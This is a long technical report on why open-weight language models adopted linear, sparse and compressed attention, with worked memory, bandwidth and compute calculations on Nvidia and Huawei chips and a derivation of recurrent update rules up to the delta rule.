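# Linear and Sparse Attention in Open-Weight Language Models: Why They Spread and What Part Hardware Limits Played

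## How attention works and why long texts make it expensive

A large language model is a neural network that continues a text one small piece at a time. Almost all are transformers, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. A transformer's core operation is attention. In the original form, called full attention, the model compares each piece of the text with every earlier piece and keeps a record of all of them in memory. This takes few computing resources for a page of text, but for a text of a million pieces it can take more than everything else the model does.

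Since 2025, many developers of open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download, whatever the licence) have replaced some or all of their full attention with methods that need less computation. Linear attention compresses the earlier text into a summary of fixed size, while sparse attention uses only part of the earlier text. Many of these developers are Chinese, and the United States has restricted which AI chips they can buy since October 2022, so one explanation is that they had to use less computing power. This report examines whether that explanation holds and how much of the change it accounts for.

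### From tokens to attention weights

Before a model processes a text, software cuts it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention step, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward step, which processes every token on its own. As the text gets longer, the attention step needs more computation per token, while the feed-forward step needs the same amount.

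In the attention step the layer multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices and gets three new vectors: a query, a key and a value. A search engine is a fair comparison. The query is the search term, the key is the label on each earlier token, and the value is the content behind the label. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, defined the operation as

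Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Here Q, K and V stack the queries, keys and values of all tokens as rows, and d is the number of entries in a key. QKᵀ is a square table of scores for how well each query matches each key. Dividing by √d stops the scores from growing with d. The softmax then raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of its row, which turns the row into positive weights that add up to one. In a language model, a mask also sets the scores of all later tokens to minus infinity, so their weights are zero and each token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens.

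For the three tokens "the dog barked", with d = 4, the query of "barked" might be (1, 1, 1, 1). These numbers are made up; a real model computes them using matrices learned in training.

| Token | Key | Query · key | Divided by √4 | Exponential | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | (1, −1, 1, −1) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 | (10, 0) |
| dog | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 | (0, 10) |
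| barked | (1, 1, 1, −1) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 | (10, 10) |

The output for "barked" is the weighted sum of the values, about (3.3, 9.1), with two thirds of the weight on "dog". A layer runs many of these operations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own matrices, and joins the results. The 2017 model had eight heads per attention step and stacks of six layers. Llama-3-70B, which Meta released in 2024, has 64 query heads and 80 layers.

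### Prefill and decode

In the example, "the" has one key to match (its own), "dog" has two and "barked" has three, which makes six comparisons. For n tokens the count is n(n + 1)/2. In every head of every layer, a thousand tokens need about half a million comparisons and a million tokens need about 500 billion, so a text a thousand times longer needs about a million times as many comparisons.

This amount of computation was reasonable in 2017. Vaswani and colleagues compared full attention, whose computation per layer grows as n²d (where d is now the full width of a token's vector), with the older recurrent layers, where it grows as nd². Attention therefore takes less computation when the text has fewer tokens than the vector has entries. Their vectors had 512 entries, and their task was translating sentences. Llama-3-70B's vectors have 8,192 entries, but the newest open-weight models accept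 a million tokens, so on long texts attention now takes more computation than a recurrent layer would.

The quadratic count applies to prefill, the pass in which the model processes its whole input before generating any output. All the input tokens are available at once, so the chip can handle them in parallel as large matrix multiplications, and its arithmetic speed limits how fast prefill runs.

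During decode, the phase in which the model writes its output, the model has to produce tokens one at a time because each depends on the one before. The mask prevents later tokens from affecting earlier ones, so the keys and values of earlier tokens never change, and the model can store them in the KV cache instead of computing them again. If the fourth token is "loudly", the model computes one new query, key and value, adds the key and value to the cache, and compares the query with the four keys now in the cache.

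The work per new token thus grows only in proportion to the length of the text. But the chip has to fetch the entire cache from memory for every new token, and in the simplest case it does only one multiplication and one addition with each number it fetches. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, describes how matrix-by-matrix work turns into matrix-by-vector work, so that memory bandwidth becomes the bottleneck and the arithmetic units sit idle. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (Singh, 2026) draws the same distinction between a compute-bound prefill and a memory-bound decode. Even with the cache, the total work still grows with the square of the text's length. A model that writes n tokens from an empty start performs n(n + 1)/2 comparisons, which matters for models that write very long answers.

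Long texts therefore require more arithmetic, memory traffic and memory space. A method can reduce one of these without reducing another.

### Smaller records, same attention

The size of the KV cache in bytes is a simple product, which Singh gives as

2 × layers × key-value heads × entries per head × tokens × bytes per number

where the 2 stands for keys and values. For Llama-3-70B it comes to about 328 kilobytes per token. The earliest widely used savings shrink one of the factors and leave full attention in place.

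Grouped-query attention (GQA) reduces the number of key-value heads by splitting the query heads into groups that each share one set of keys and values. An earlier method, multi-query attention, goes further and uses a single set for all heads. In *GQA* (2023), Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues at Google converted a trained model, T5-XXL, to both forms using 5% of its original training compute, then tested it on summarisation, translation and question answering. The original model took 1.51 seconds per sample and scored 47.2 on average. Multi-query attention took 0.24 seconds and scored 46.6. GQA with eight groups took 0.28 seconds and scored 47.1, so it was nearly as fast as multi-query attention and scored nearly as well as the original. Ainslie and colleagues acknowledge that the test is limited because T5 has a separate encoder, unlike today's chat models, and because the summarisation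 scores count overlapping words.

Multi-head latent attention (MLA), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, stores one short compressed vector per token and layer. Learned matrices then recover every head's keys and values from it. The vector has 576 entries in DeepSeek-V2, while Llama-3-70B stores 2,048 numbers per token and layer. MLA is more complicated to build, and Raschka reports in *A Visual Guide to Attention Variants in Modern LLMs* that colleagues consider it worthwhile only in models above roughly 100 billion parameters. This evidence is secondhand, but it is consistent with the choices of the Indian developer Sarvam, which used GQA in its 30-billion-parameter model and MLA in its 105-billion-parameter model.

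*The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*, a survey from Alibaba (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026), points out that both methods reduce only how much the cache grows with each token, so doubling the text still doubles the cache. Neither method reduces the number of comparisons in prefill, because every query head still has to compare each token with every earlier one.

### Four kinds of alternative

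**Linear and recurrent layers** do not keep a list of earlier tokens. Without the softmax, (QKᵀ)V equals Q(KᵀV), and KᵀV is a small matrix whose size does not depend on the length of the text. The layer can update this matrix with each token and then discard the token. *Efficient Attention Mechanisms for Large Language Models* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that this reduces computation from L²d to Ld² for a text of L tokens. State-space layers, of which Mamba is the best known, use a different method to produce a similar fixed-size state. None of these layers can look up an individual earlier token.

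**Sliding windows** keep the softmax but limit it to the most recent tokens, say the last thousand. Vaswani and colleagues proposed such a restriction for very long sequences and noted that information from further back then has to travel through the layers one window at a time. With a window of a thousand tokens, information from 50,000 tokens back needs about fifty layers to arrive.

**Learned sparse selection** lets the model pick which earlier tokens to read for each query. In DeepSeek's version, described in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a small scoring network called the indexer rates all earlier tokens, and the main attention reads the 2,048 with the highest scores. At 131,072 tokens, that is one sixty-fourth of the text. The main attention's computation now scales with L × 2,048 instead of L², but the indexer still compares every token with every earlier one. Each comparison takes little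 compute because the indexer has few heads and uses 8-bit numbers, but its total computation remains quadratic in prefill. In decode, its computation per token still grows with the length of the text, according to *ADIndex* (2026). *IndexCache* (2026) also puts the indexer's computation at L² for every layer and finds that it becomes a significant share of all attention computation at long lengths.

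Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) avoid this with a tree in *Recursive Sparse Attention*. They summarise every 16 tokens in one node, every 16 nodes in a higher node, and so on, then search from the top down. The search checks at most 4,096 candidates at each level, and four levels are enough for two million tokens, so it checks at most 16,384 candidates per query. The computation per query grows with the logarithm of the text's length. They tried the method on a model with 4 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

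**Compression along the text** merges the cache entries of several neighbouring tokens into one. This reduces the number of entries, whereas GQA and MLA make each entry smaller. Merging loses detail within each group. DeepSeek used two strengths of compression in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), combining the milder one with sparse selection. It estimates that at a million tokens its larger model needs 27% of the computation per token and 10% of the cache of *DeepSeek-V3.2*.

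"Sub-quadratic" is used loosely in this field. Strictly, it means total computation grows more slowly than the square of the text's length, and by that standard the alternatives divide as follows.

| Attention layer | What it stores | Prefill work for L tokens | Entries read per new token | Strictly sub-quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention, with or without GQA or MLA | one entry per token | L² | L | no |
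| Linear or recurrent | one fixed-size state | L | the state only | yes |
| Sliding window of w tokens | the last w entries | L × w | w | yes |
| Selection of k tokens with a plain indexer | one entry per token, plus index keys | L × k, plus L² for the indexer | k, plus a scan of L index keys | no |
| Selection through a tree | one entry per token, plus summaries | L × log L | grows as log L | yes |
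| Compression by a factor m | one entry per m tokens | L² / m | L / m | no |

Selection, in either form, reduces how much data is read but not how much is stored, since a later query may need any token. Compression reduces both by a fixed factor. A tenfold reduction can decide whether a service is affordable, even if the work still grows quadratically with the length of the text.

Few developers use only one kind of layer. A hybrid model mixes full-attention layers with layers that need less computation, and a 3:1 hybrid has three of these lighter layers for each full-attention layer. According to Raschka, developers mix them because a recurrent state compresses the past, while an attention layer can go back to individual tokens. A hybrid's computation still grows quadratically with the length of the text. A 3:1 hybrid with recurrent layers does a quarter of the quadratic work of a full-attention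 model and has about a quarter of the growing cache, which still grows linearly.

### Three explanations and what each predicts

Developers of open-weight models publish the parameters and configuration files, so anyone can see which kind of attention each layer uses. Closed developers seldom disclose this. In their inventory of 59 releases, Tan and colleagues write "undisclosed" where the design is unknown rather than guess.

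One possible explanation for the spread of linear and sparse attention is chip scarcity caused by export controls. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800 chips, a cut-down version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, and Zhao and colleagues present the model's design as fitted to that hardware. If scarcity drove the change, Chinese developers should have adopted these methods earlier and more extensively than developers with plenty of chips. They should also have moved when supply tightened, and chosen methods that saved whichever was scarcest of computing power, memory space and bandwidth. Well-supplied developers should have had little reason to follow. Zhao and colleagues also estimate that models' memory needs grow by more than 1,000% a year, while high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside an AI chip, grows by less than 50%. This supports the scarcity explanation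 less than it seems to, because developers in the United States face the same gap.

**Demand for long texts** would affect every developer. Reasoning models write long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, and agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, accumulate long histories of their actions. Singh describes requests growing from about a thousand tokens toward a hundred thousand or a million. DeepSeek gives this reason in *DeepSeek-V4*, saying that the quadratic growth in attention's computation holds back longer reasoning, agent work and analysis across many documents. If this demand explains the spread, more efficient attention should appear on both sides of the Pacific, soon after reasoning models arrived in late 2024. It should appear mostly in models meant for long tasks, since models for short exchanges could keep full attention.

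Another possible explanation for the timing is that **the methods became good enough**. The cost problem was clear in 2017 and linear attention dates from 2020, yet the leading open-weight models kept full attention for years, perhaps because the substitutes made them worse. DeepSeek's own comparison from 2025 suggests that this has changed. Its sparse model had similar benchmark results and closely matched user ratings to the full-attention model it was built from, though the match is a little less impressive because the sparse model had almost a trillion tokens of further training. Tan and colleagues accept that trained sparse attention can match full attention only under certain conditions, including that the model reads enough tokens for the task. If quality was the obstacle, developers in any country should adopt these methods after publications show that they hold up in controlled comparisons,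 and a developer whose tests show a loss of quality should return to full attention even when chips are scarce.

All three explanations can be true at once, and much of the obvious evidence fits more than one of them. When DeepSeek wrote in *DeepSeek-V3.2* that full attention obstructs the deployment and further training of open models, it described both a shortage and a growing need. It is more informative to compare developers with many chips to developers with few, when both face the same tasks at the same date and can choose from the same published methods, because the explanations lead to different predictions there.

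## Calculated costs in memory, bandwidth and computation

A worked example shows how much computation, memory and memory bandwidth each kind of attention uses, and so which shortage each kind would relieve.

### Memory for one long text

The example is an invented model with 60 layers. Each layer uses GQA, with 64 query heads sharing 8 key-value heads, and each head works with vectors of 128 numbers. The cache stores each number in 2 bytes. The model uses 17 billion parameters for each token, the same number that Zuo, Lin and colleagues (2025) give for Meta's Llama 4 models in *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384*. Those are mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many feed-forward blocks, so each token uses only a small part of the total parameters.

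For each token, a layer stores a key and a value for each of the 8 key-value heads:

2 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes = 4,096 bytes, or 4 KiB

Over 60 layers this comes to 240 KiB per token. A text of 131,072 tokens needs 30 GiB of cache, and one of 1,048,576 tokens needs 240 GiB. (A GiB is about 7% more than a gigabyte.) Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, has 80 GB of memory. The cache for a single user's million-token text would fill at least three H100s before the operator loaded any of the model's parameters.

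Now suppose that the developer replaces three layers in every four with recurrent layers, the ratio that Raschka reports for Qwen3-Next and Kimi Linear. Each of the 45 recurrent layers has 32 heads, and each head keeps a state of 128 by 128 numbers in 32-bit precision. The state takes

32 × 128 × 128 × 4 bytes = 2,097,152 bytes, or 2 MiB per layer

and 90 MiB in all. The cache of the other 15 layers reaches 60 GiB at a million tokens. Almost all the memory that remains is in the full-attention layers, so making the recurrent state smaller would save next to nothing.

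One layer's recurrent state takes 2 MiB, as much memory as 512 cached tokens. For texts shorter than that, the recurrent layer needs more memory than the layer it replaced. A sliding window of 512 tokens would also take 2 MiB per layer, so at this size a developer choosing between them has to decide on grounds other than memory.

These results are in the range of real models. vLLM, an open-source project for running language models, puts the 16-bit cache for 1,048,576 tokens at 83.9 GiB for a model built like DeepSeek-V3.2 and 9.62 GiB for DeepSeek-V4. DeepSeek-V3.2 combines MLA with sparse selection. Its 83.9 GiB is 1,408 bytes per token per layer. The MLA vector takes 1,152 of those bytes and the indexer's keys take the other 256, so sparse selection makes the cache 22% larger than it would be with MLA alone.

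### Arithmetic in decode and prefill

In decode, matching one head's query with one cached key takes 128 multiplications and about as many additions. Adding up the weighted values takes the same again. For every cached token, a layer therefore performs

4 × 64 × 128 = 32,768 operations

and the 60 layers together perform about 1.97 million. The rest of the model does one multiplication and one addition with each active parameter, or 34 billion operations per token, however long the text is. Dividing 34 billion by 1.97 million gives about 17,300. Once the text is longer than 17,300 tokens, attention needs more arithmetic than everything else in the model. At 131,072 tokens it needs 7.6 times as much, and at a million tokens 61 times. In the hybrid, where only 15 layers compare tokens, the crossover moves to about 69,000 tokens.

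In prefill, a token has on average only half the text before it, so the crossover comes at twice the length, about 34,600 tokens. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (Lai, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Chinese developer MiniMax, gives the general formula for one layer of GQA as 2 × query heads × head size × N² operations for N tokens. With an input of 131,072 tokens, attention in the example model takes about 17 quadrillion operations and the rest of the model takes 4.5 quadrillion.

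### Operations per byte

Arithmetic intensity is the number of operations a calculation performs for each byte it moves to or from memory. Every chip has a corresponding ratio, its computing power divided by its memory bandwidth. If a calculation's intensity is below this ratio, bandwidth limits its speed because the arithmetic units have to wait for data. If the intensity is higher, computing power limits the speed.

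During decode, GQA performs 32,768 operations and reads 4,096 bytes per layer for each cached token, or 8 operations per byte. This ratio doesn't depend on head size or text length. It is set by the number of query heads that share each key, because the chip fetches a key once and uses it for 8 queries. Lai and colleagues reach the same rule. Storing the cache in 8-bit numbers would halve the bytes and raise the ratio to 16.

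Operators often make better use of a chip by serving many users in one batch, but batching does little for attention. With one user, the chip performs two operations for each 2-byte parameter it fetches, or one per byte. With a hundred users, it performs two hundred operations for each parameter it fetches. Mixture-of-experts models gain less, because different users' tokens go to different feed-forward blocks. In attention, each user's text has its own cache, so each new user adds bytes and operations in the same proportion, and the ratio stays at 8 operations per byte. Long texts also reduce the number of users who fit in a batch. In the service that Zuo and colleagues built on Huawei chips, each chip handled 128 requests at a time when prompts and answers had 1,024 tokens each, but 96 when prompts had 4,096 tokens and answers 256. They attribute the difference to the space that the cache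 takes up. A large cache therefore slows the feed-forward layers too, because fewer users share each parameter that the chip fetches.

MLA has a far higher intensity. In DeepSeek's version a layer caches 576 numbers per token, and all 128 query heads use the same 576. The software can multiply each query by the key-recovery matrix in advance, so that the query matches the compressed vector directly and the chip never has to write out separate keys. Each head then performs 576 multiplications and additions for the score, and 512 more for the value, which consists of 512 of the same cached numbers. Per cached token this gives

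128 × 2 × (576 + 512) = 278,528 operations

for 576 × 2 = 1,152 bytes, or about 242 operations per byte. Liao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *AMLA*, a Huawei paper on running MLA on the company's own chips, list the same 242, along with 121 for MLA with 64 heads, 8 for GQA and 1 for attention in which every query head has its own keys and values.

MLA gets part of its saving in bytes by doing more arithmetic. If the example model kept its 64 query heads but used MLA instead of GQA, it would read 28% as many bytes per cached token and perform 4.25 times as many operations.

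Recurrent layers have a very low arithmetic intensity. For each new token, the chip reads the whole state, updates it and writes it back, which moves 8 bytes for every 32-bit number. In the simplest form of linear attention, the chip performs four operations on each number, so the intensity is 0.5 operations per byte. Bandwidth therefore limits these layers on any chip, but the traffic is small and does not grow with context length. Reading and writing a 2 MiB state takes as long as reading the cache of 1,024 tokens.

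In prefill, the chip can hold the queries of 128 tokens while it fetches a key and use that key for 128 × 8 queries, which raises the intensity of GQA to about 1,000 operations per byte. With sparse selection, neighbouring tokens may select different parts of the text, so they can't always share a fetched key. Lai and colleagues calculate that if the chip takes the queries one by one, intensity falls back to the decode figure, which is the number of queries per key. Their software instead fetches each block of 128 cached tokens once, gathers all the queries that selected it, and merges the partial results later. Reading and writing these partial results limits the intensity to about two thirds of the block size, or 85 operations per byte.

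### What the chips offer

Nvidia lists the H100's computing power as 1,979 trillion operations per second (TFLOPS) with 16-bit numbers, but notes that this assumes the chip can skip half the multiplications because the weights are zero in a fixed pattern. (Nvidia calls this sparsity, but it is unrelated to sparse attention.) Ordinary calculations run at half that rate, about 989 TFLOPS. Dividing by the bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes per second gives 295 operations per byte. *SGEMM-cube* (2025) gives the same figure, and 153 for the A100, the previous generation. Computing power tripled between the two chips while bandwidth rose by about two thirds, so even buyers with unrestricted access to the newest chips had more reason than before to reduce how much data attention reads.

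The H800, the cut-down H100 for China, seems to have slower links between chips than the H100 but to match it in everything that attention on a single chip depends on. DeepSeek's MLA software reached 660 TFLOPS on the H800. Liao and colleagues give this as 66.7% of the theoretical peak, which must therefore be about 989 TFLOPS, the same as the H100's. They also give it as 80% of a throttled peak, which would be about 825 TFLOPS and 246 operations per byte. Zuo and colleagues put the H800's memory at 80 GB. The evidence for its memory bandwidth is indirect. *SMC-AI* (2026) describes a GPU, probably the H800, with 80 GB of memory, a bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes per second and links to neighbouring chips of 400 gigabytes per second. Nvidia gives 900 gigabytes per second for the H100's links.

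Nvidia changed much more in the H20, a later model for China. Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance* and Chiao's (2023) *GPU Performance (Data Sheets) Quick Reference (2023)* both list 148 TFLOPS, 96 GB of memory and 4.0 terabytes per second of bandwidth. If these figures are correct, the H20's ratio of computing power to bandwidth is 37 operations per byte, though neither source is the manufacturer. The H20 has 15% of the H100's computing power but 19% more bandwidth.

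Huawei's Ascend 910B comes in several models. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found figures of 280 to 400 TFLOPS in technical documents. It also found that most models have 64 GB of memory and 1.6 terabytes per second of bandwidth, while the weakest has half of each. *Adaptive Matrix Multiplication for Dynamic Shapes on Ascend NPUs* (2026) gives 376 TFLOPS for the 24-core version, or 235 operations per byte at 1.6 terabytes per second.

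The 910C puts two such dies in one package, with 128 GB of memory and 3.2 terabytes per second of bandwidth. Its maximum computing power has to be worked out from other numbers. Liao and colleagues reached 614 TFLOPS and call this 86.8% of the maximum, which implies 707. The efficiency figures of Zuo and colleagues imply 1,504 TFLOPS with 8-bit numbers, or 752 with 16-bit ones if the usual halving applies. In the keynote speech *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, Xu (2025) gives up to 300,000 TFLOPS for 384 of the chips, or 781 each. These results may differ partly because of what Huawei counts. According to CSET, the company's peak figures for the 910B include the vector units, which work on single elements and contribute little to large matrix multiplications.

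For the newer 950PR, Xu announced 1,000 TFLOPS with 8-bit numbers and 2,000 with 4-bit numbers, and Tom's Hardware lists 128 GB of memory and a bandwidth of 1.6 terabytes per second. The Atlas 350, the card Huawei went on to sell, has less of each. Tom's Hardware reports 1,560 TFLOPS with 4-bit numbers and 112 GB of memory, and Tech Edt's *Huawei unveils Atlas 350 accelerator with high-performance AI compute capabilities* gives a bandwidth of up to 1.4 terabytes per second. Huawei's announcement has no 16-bit figure, so the table assumes that speed halves each time the numbers double in length.

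| Chip | 16-bit TFLOPS | Memory | Bandwidth (TB/s) | Operations per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 989 | 80 GB | 3.35 | 295 |
| Nvidia H800 | 989 (estimate) | 80 GB | 3.35 (estimate) | 295 (estimate) |
| Nvidia H20 | 148 (press) | 96 GB (press) | 4.0 (press) | 37 |
| Huawei 910B, 24 cores | 376 | 64 GB | 1.6 | 235 |
| Huawei 910C | 707–781 (estimate) | 128 GB | 3.2 | 221–244 (estimate) |
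| Huawei 950PR, as announced | 500 (estimate) | 128 GB (press) | 1.6 (press) | 313 (estimate) |
| Huawei 950PR, as sold | 390 (estimate) | 112 GB (press) | 1.4 (press) | 279 (estimate) |

### Which limit applies on each chip

GQA in decode performs 8 operations per byte read, and even the H20 can do 37, so bandwidth limits it on all of these chips. In prefill, full attention performs about 1,000 operations per byte, so computing power limits it on all of them. The chips differ in how severe each limit is. The next table gives the shortest possible times for the example model and its hybrid version with a text of 131,072 tokens. The prefill times cover the whole model, while the decode times cover only attention for one new token. The times for the 910C assume 707 TFLOPS. Real software is slower, and one chip might not hold the whole model, but the relative times are still informative.

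| Chip | Prefill, GQA | Prefill, hybrid | Decode, GQA | Decode, hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 or H800 | 22 s | 9 s | 9.6 ms | 2.5 ms |
| H20 | 144 s | 59 s | 8.1 ms | 2.1 ms |
| 910B | 57 s | 23 s | 20.1 ms | 5.2 ms |
| 910C | 30 s | 12 s | 10.1 ms | 2.6 ms |
| 950PR, as sold | 55 s | 22 s | 23.0 ms | 5.9 ms |

Prefill takes nearly seven times as long on the H20 as on the H100, but decode is slightly faster. The 910B takes more than twice as long as the H100 for both. The 950PR has the slowest decode in the table, which is consistent with Xu's presentation of it as a prefill chip with cheaper memory. Xu assigns decode and training to a sister chip, the 950DT, which has 144 GB of memory and 4 terabytes per second of bandwidth.

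The hybrid makes prefill about 2.5 times as fast and decode nearly four times as fast on every chip, so the proportional gain is the same on an H100 as on an H20. But it saves 86 seconds of prefill on the H20 and only 13 on the H100, and the larger saving could decide whether a service is usable.

The choice of chip matters most for MLA. Its 242 operations per byte are close to what the H800 and the 910C can deliver, so it keeps both the memory and the arithmetic units busy, which is why Liao and colleagues call it particularly well suited to these two chips. The H20 can deliver only 37 operations per byte, so its computing power limits MLA even in decode. In the example model, with 64 query heads, replacing GQA with MLA would make attention in decode 3.6 times as fast on an H100 but only about 9% faster on an H20. DeepSeek's version of MLA, with 128 heads, would take almost twice as long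 per cached token on the H20 as the example model's GQA.

### Which design suits which shortage

The sparse version of the example model selects 2,048 tokens in blocks, as in the MiniMax design, and has one 128-number index key per token in each layer. At a million tokens, the example model would need the following for each user and each new token.

| Attention in the example model | Cache and state stored | Read per new token | Attention operations per new token |
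|---|---|---|---|
| GQA in all layers | 240 GiB | 240 GiB | 2.1 trillion |
| MLA in all layers | 67.5 GiB | 67.5 GiB | 8.8 trillion |
| 3:1 hybrid with recurrent layers | 60.1 GiB | 60.1 GiB | 0.5 trillion |
| GQA with sparse selection | 255 GiB | 15.5 GiB | 0.13 trillion |

MLA, hybrids and compression along the text suit a developer who is short of memory. Selection alone doesn't help, because it stores slightly more than full attention. If bandwidth is short, all the alternatives help, selection most. If computing power is short, selection or a hybrid is the better choice, and MLA is suitable only if something else reduces the number of tokens it compares, as selection does in DeepSeek-V3.2.

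Selection is less efficient on some chips than the table suggests. In prefill, its 85 operations per byte are more than the H20 needs to keep its arithmetic units busy but under a third of what the H800 needs, so the H800 would turn less of the saved arithmetic into saved time. Scattered reading can also waste bandwidth. Xu says Huawei's Ascend chips before the 950 series access memory in pieces of 512 bytes, and the newer ones in pieces of 128. In the example model, one head's key for one token takes 256 bytes. If the software stores each head's keys separately, an older Ascend chip that fetches a single selected key would discard half of what it reads. Selecting whole blocks of neighbouring tokens avoids this.

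The shortage explanation therefore predicts different designs for different chips. A developer who depends on H20s has too little computing power for prefill and for training, which also processes many tokens at once, and should prefer selection, windows or recurrent layers. The 910B has less computing power, bandwidth and memory than the H100, which favours hybrids and compression. A developer with too few H800s still has good chips, so the shortage makes every saving more valuable but favours no particular design. An American developer with too few H100s to serve its customers is in much the same position.

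Developers can make these predictions less reliable by splitting the work between different kinds of chip. Zuo and colleagues run prefill and decode on separate groups of chips, and a company with several kinds could run decode on its H20s and prefill on the others. A design that fits one chip badly is therefore weak evidence against a shortage, unless we know the developer had only that chip.

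## How linear attention and other recurrent layers work

A recurrent layer replaces the KV cache with a fixed-size matrix, which it updates once per token. Current designs differ mainly in the update rule. They all start from the same change to softmax attention, but that change has faults, which later designs fixed one at a time. The last rule derived here is Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, described in *Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin et al., 2025).

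### From softmax to a running sum

For token t, full attention computes

oₜ = Σ exp(qₜ·kᵢ) vᵢ / Σ exp(qₜ·kᵢ)

where both sums run over tokens 1 to t. (This leaves out the division by √d.) The exponential is the obstacle to saving memory. It mixes the query with each key in a way that nobody can undo afterwards, so the layer has to keep every key and go through them all again for each new query.

Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues (2020), in *Transformers are RNNs*, replaced exp(q·k) with φ(q)·φ(k). Here φ is a feature map, a fixed function that turns one vector into another. Each term of the upper sum is now the number φ(kᵢ)·φ(qₜ) times the vector vᵢ. The same term equals the matrix vᵢφ(kᵢ)ᵀ times the vector φ(qₜ). Since φ(qₜ) appears in every term, the layer can add up the matrices first and multiply by the query once, at the end:

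Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + vₜφ(kₜ)ᵀ

zₜ = zₜ₋₁ + φ(kₜ)

oₜ = Sₜφ(qₜ) / (zₜ·φ(qₜ))

The reordering is exact, so any difference from softmax attention comes from the choice of φ. When q and k are single numbers, e^(qk) = 1 + qk + (qk)²/2 + (qk)³/6 and so on. Each term splits into a part that depends on q and a part that depends on k, but the series never ends, so a φ that reproduces softmax exactly needs infinitely many entries. Katharopoulos and colleagues chose a φ that replaces each entry x with x + 1 if x is positive and eˣ otherwise, which keeps all the weights positive. They also considered stopping the series at the squared terms. With keys of 128 numbers, that requires about 16,000 features, so it saves arithmetic only on texts longer than about 16,000 tokens.

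Most later designs drop both φ and the divisor. They keep the numbers in range by scaling queries and keys to length one and normalising the output. What remains is the basic form of linear attention:

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ

oₜ = Sₜqₜ

(*Kimi Linear* and many other papers use the transpose of S, which reverses the order of multiplication.) If keys and values each have 128 numbers, S has 16,384 entries per head, however long the text is.

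The update is older than the transformer. In 1991 and 1992, Schmidhuber described a "slow" network that learns to change the weights of a "fast" one by adding products of two vectors to them. *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2021) showed that linear attention does the same thing, apart from the divisor. The paper treats S as a memory that maps keys to values, which makes the memory's faults easier to see.

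### Old values that fade

SGLang's *Kimi K3*, a guide from an open-source project for running language models, illustrates the problem with a text that first places a person in Beijing and later reports a move to Shanghai. Let the value for Beijing be 5 and the value for Shanghai be 2, both stored under the key (1, 0). Values are single numbers here, so S is a row of two entries. The first write gives S = (5, 0), and the second adds to it, giving S = (7, 0). A query equal to the key then returns 7, which is neither the old value nor the new one.

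The simplest repair multiplies the old state by a constant α below one before each write:

Sₜ = αSₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ

With α = 0.5, the query returns 4.5. Lightning Attention, which MiniMax used in its MiniMax-01 model of January 2025, also has a fixed decay, with a different constant for each head. *Kimi Linear* describes RetNet, an earlier design, in the same form. Because the constant doesn't change with the text, a value fades at the same rate whether or not it is relevant later. At α = 0.99, it keeps 37% of its strength after 100 tokens and 0.004% after 1,000.

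Mamba-2, a state-space design from 2024, computes the decay from the current token:

Sₜ = αₜSₜ₋₁ + βₜvₜkₜᵀ

The second number, βₜ, sets the strength of the write. If the model sets αₜ to 0 when the 2 arrives, the query correctly returns 2, but the layer also loses everything it had stored under other keys, because αₜ multiplies the whole matrix.

### The delta rule

To replace one value and leave the others, the layer has to find out what it already holds under the current key. Schlag and colleagues brought in the delta rule for this, an error-correcting rule that Widrow and Hoff published in 1960. The layer reads the old value Sₜ₋₁kₜ, subtracts it from the new value, and writes only the difference:

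Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + βₜ(vₜ − Sₜ₋₁kₜ)kₜᵀ

DeltaNet uses this update. In the example, the old value is 5 and the difference is −3. With β = 1, the state goes from (5, 0) to (2, 0), and the query returns 2. With β = 0.5, it returns 3.5, halfway between the old and new values.

The rule depends on keys of length one because a write multiplies the old value under its key by 1 − β‖k‖². For a key of length one, this factor lies between 0 and 1. For a key of length two and β = 1, it is −3, so each write triples the old value and flips its sign.

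The delta rule is also a step of gradient descent, the method used to train neural networks. The error is ½‖Sk − v‖² and β is the learning rate, so the layer in effect trains a very small linear model on the text while the large model runs. Plain linear attention also takes gradient descent steps, but on −v·Sk. This quantity has no minimum, which is why *Kimi Linear* describes the state as growing without bound.

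A third token then writes 10 under the key (0.6, 0.8). This key also has length one, but it overlaps the first key, with a dot product of 0.6. The state (2, 0) therefore returns 1.2 for it, although no token has written under this key yet. The delta rule writes the difference, 10 − 1.2 = 8.8, and the state becomes (7.28, 7.04). The table shows what each rule returns after all three writes.

| Update rule | First key (should be 2) | Second key (should be 10) |
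|---|---|---|
| Additive | 13 | 14.2 |
| Fixed decay, α = 0.5 | 8.25 | 11.35 |
| Chosen decay, 0 before the 2 and 1 before the 10 | 8 | 11.2 |
| Delta rule, β = 1 | 7.28 | 10 |

Only the delta rule returns the latest value correctly, but it corrupts the earlier one. If the new key had been (0, 1), at a right angle to the first, the two values would not have mixed. But Schlag and colleagues point out that at most d keys of d entries each can all be at right angles to one another. With 128 entries, some keys must overlap once a text has more than 128 tokens.

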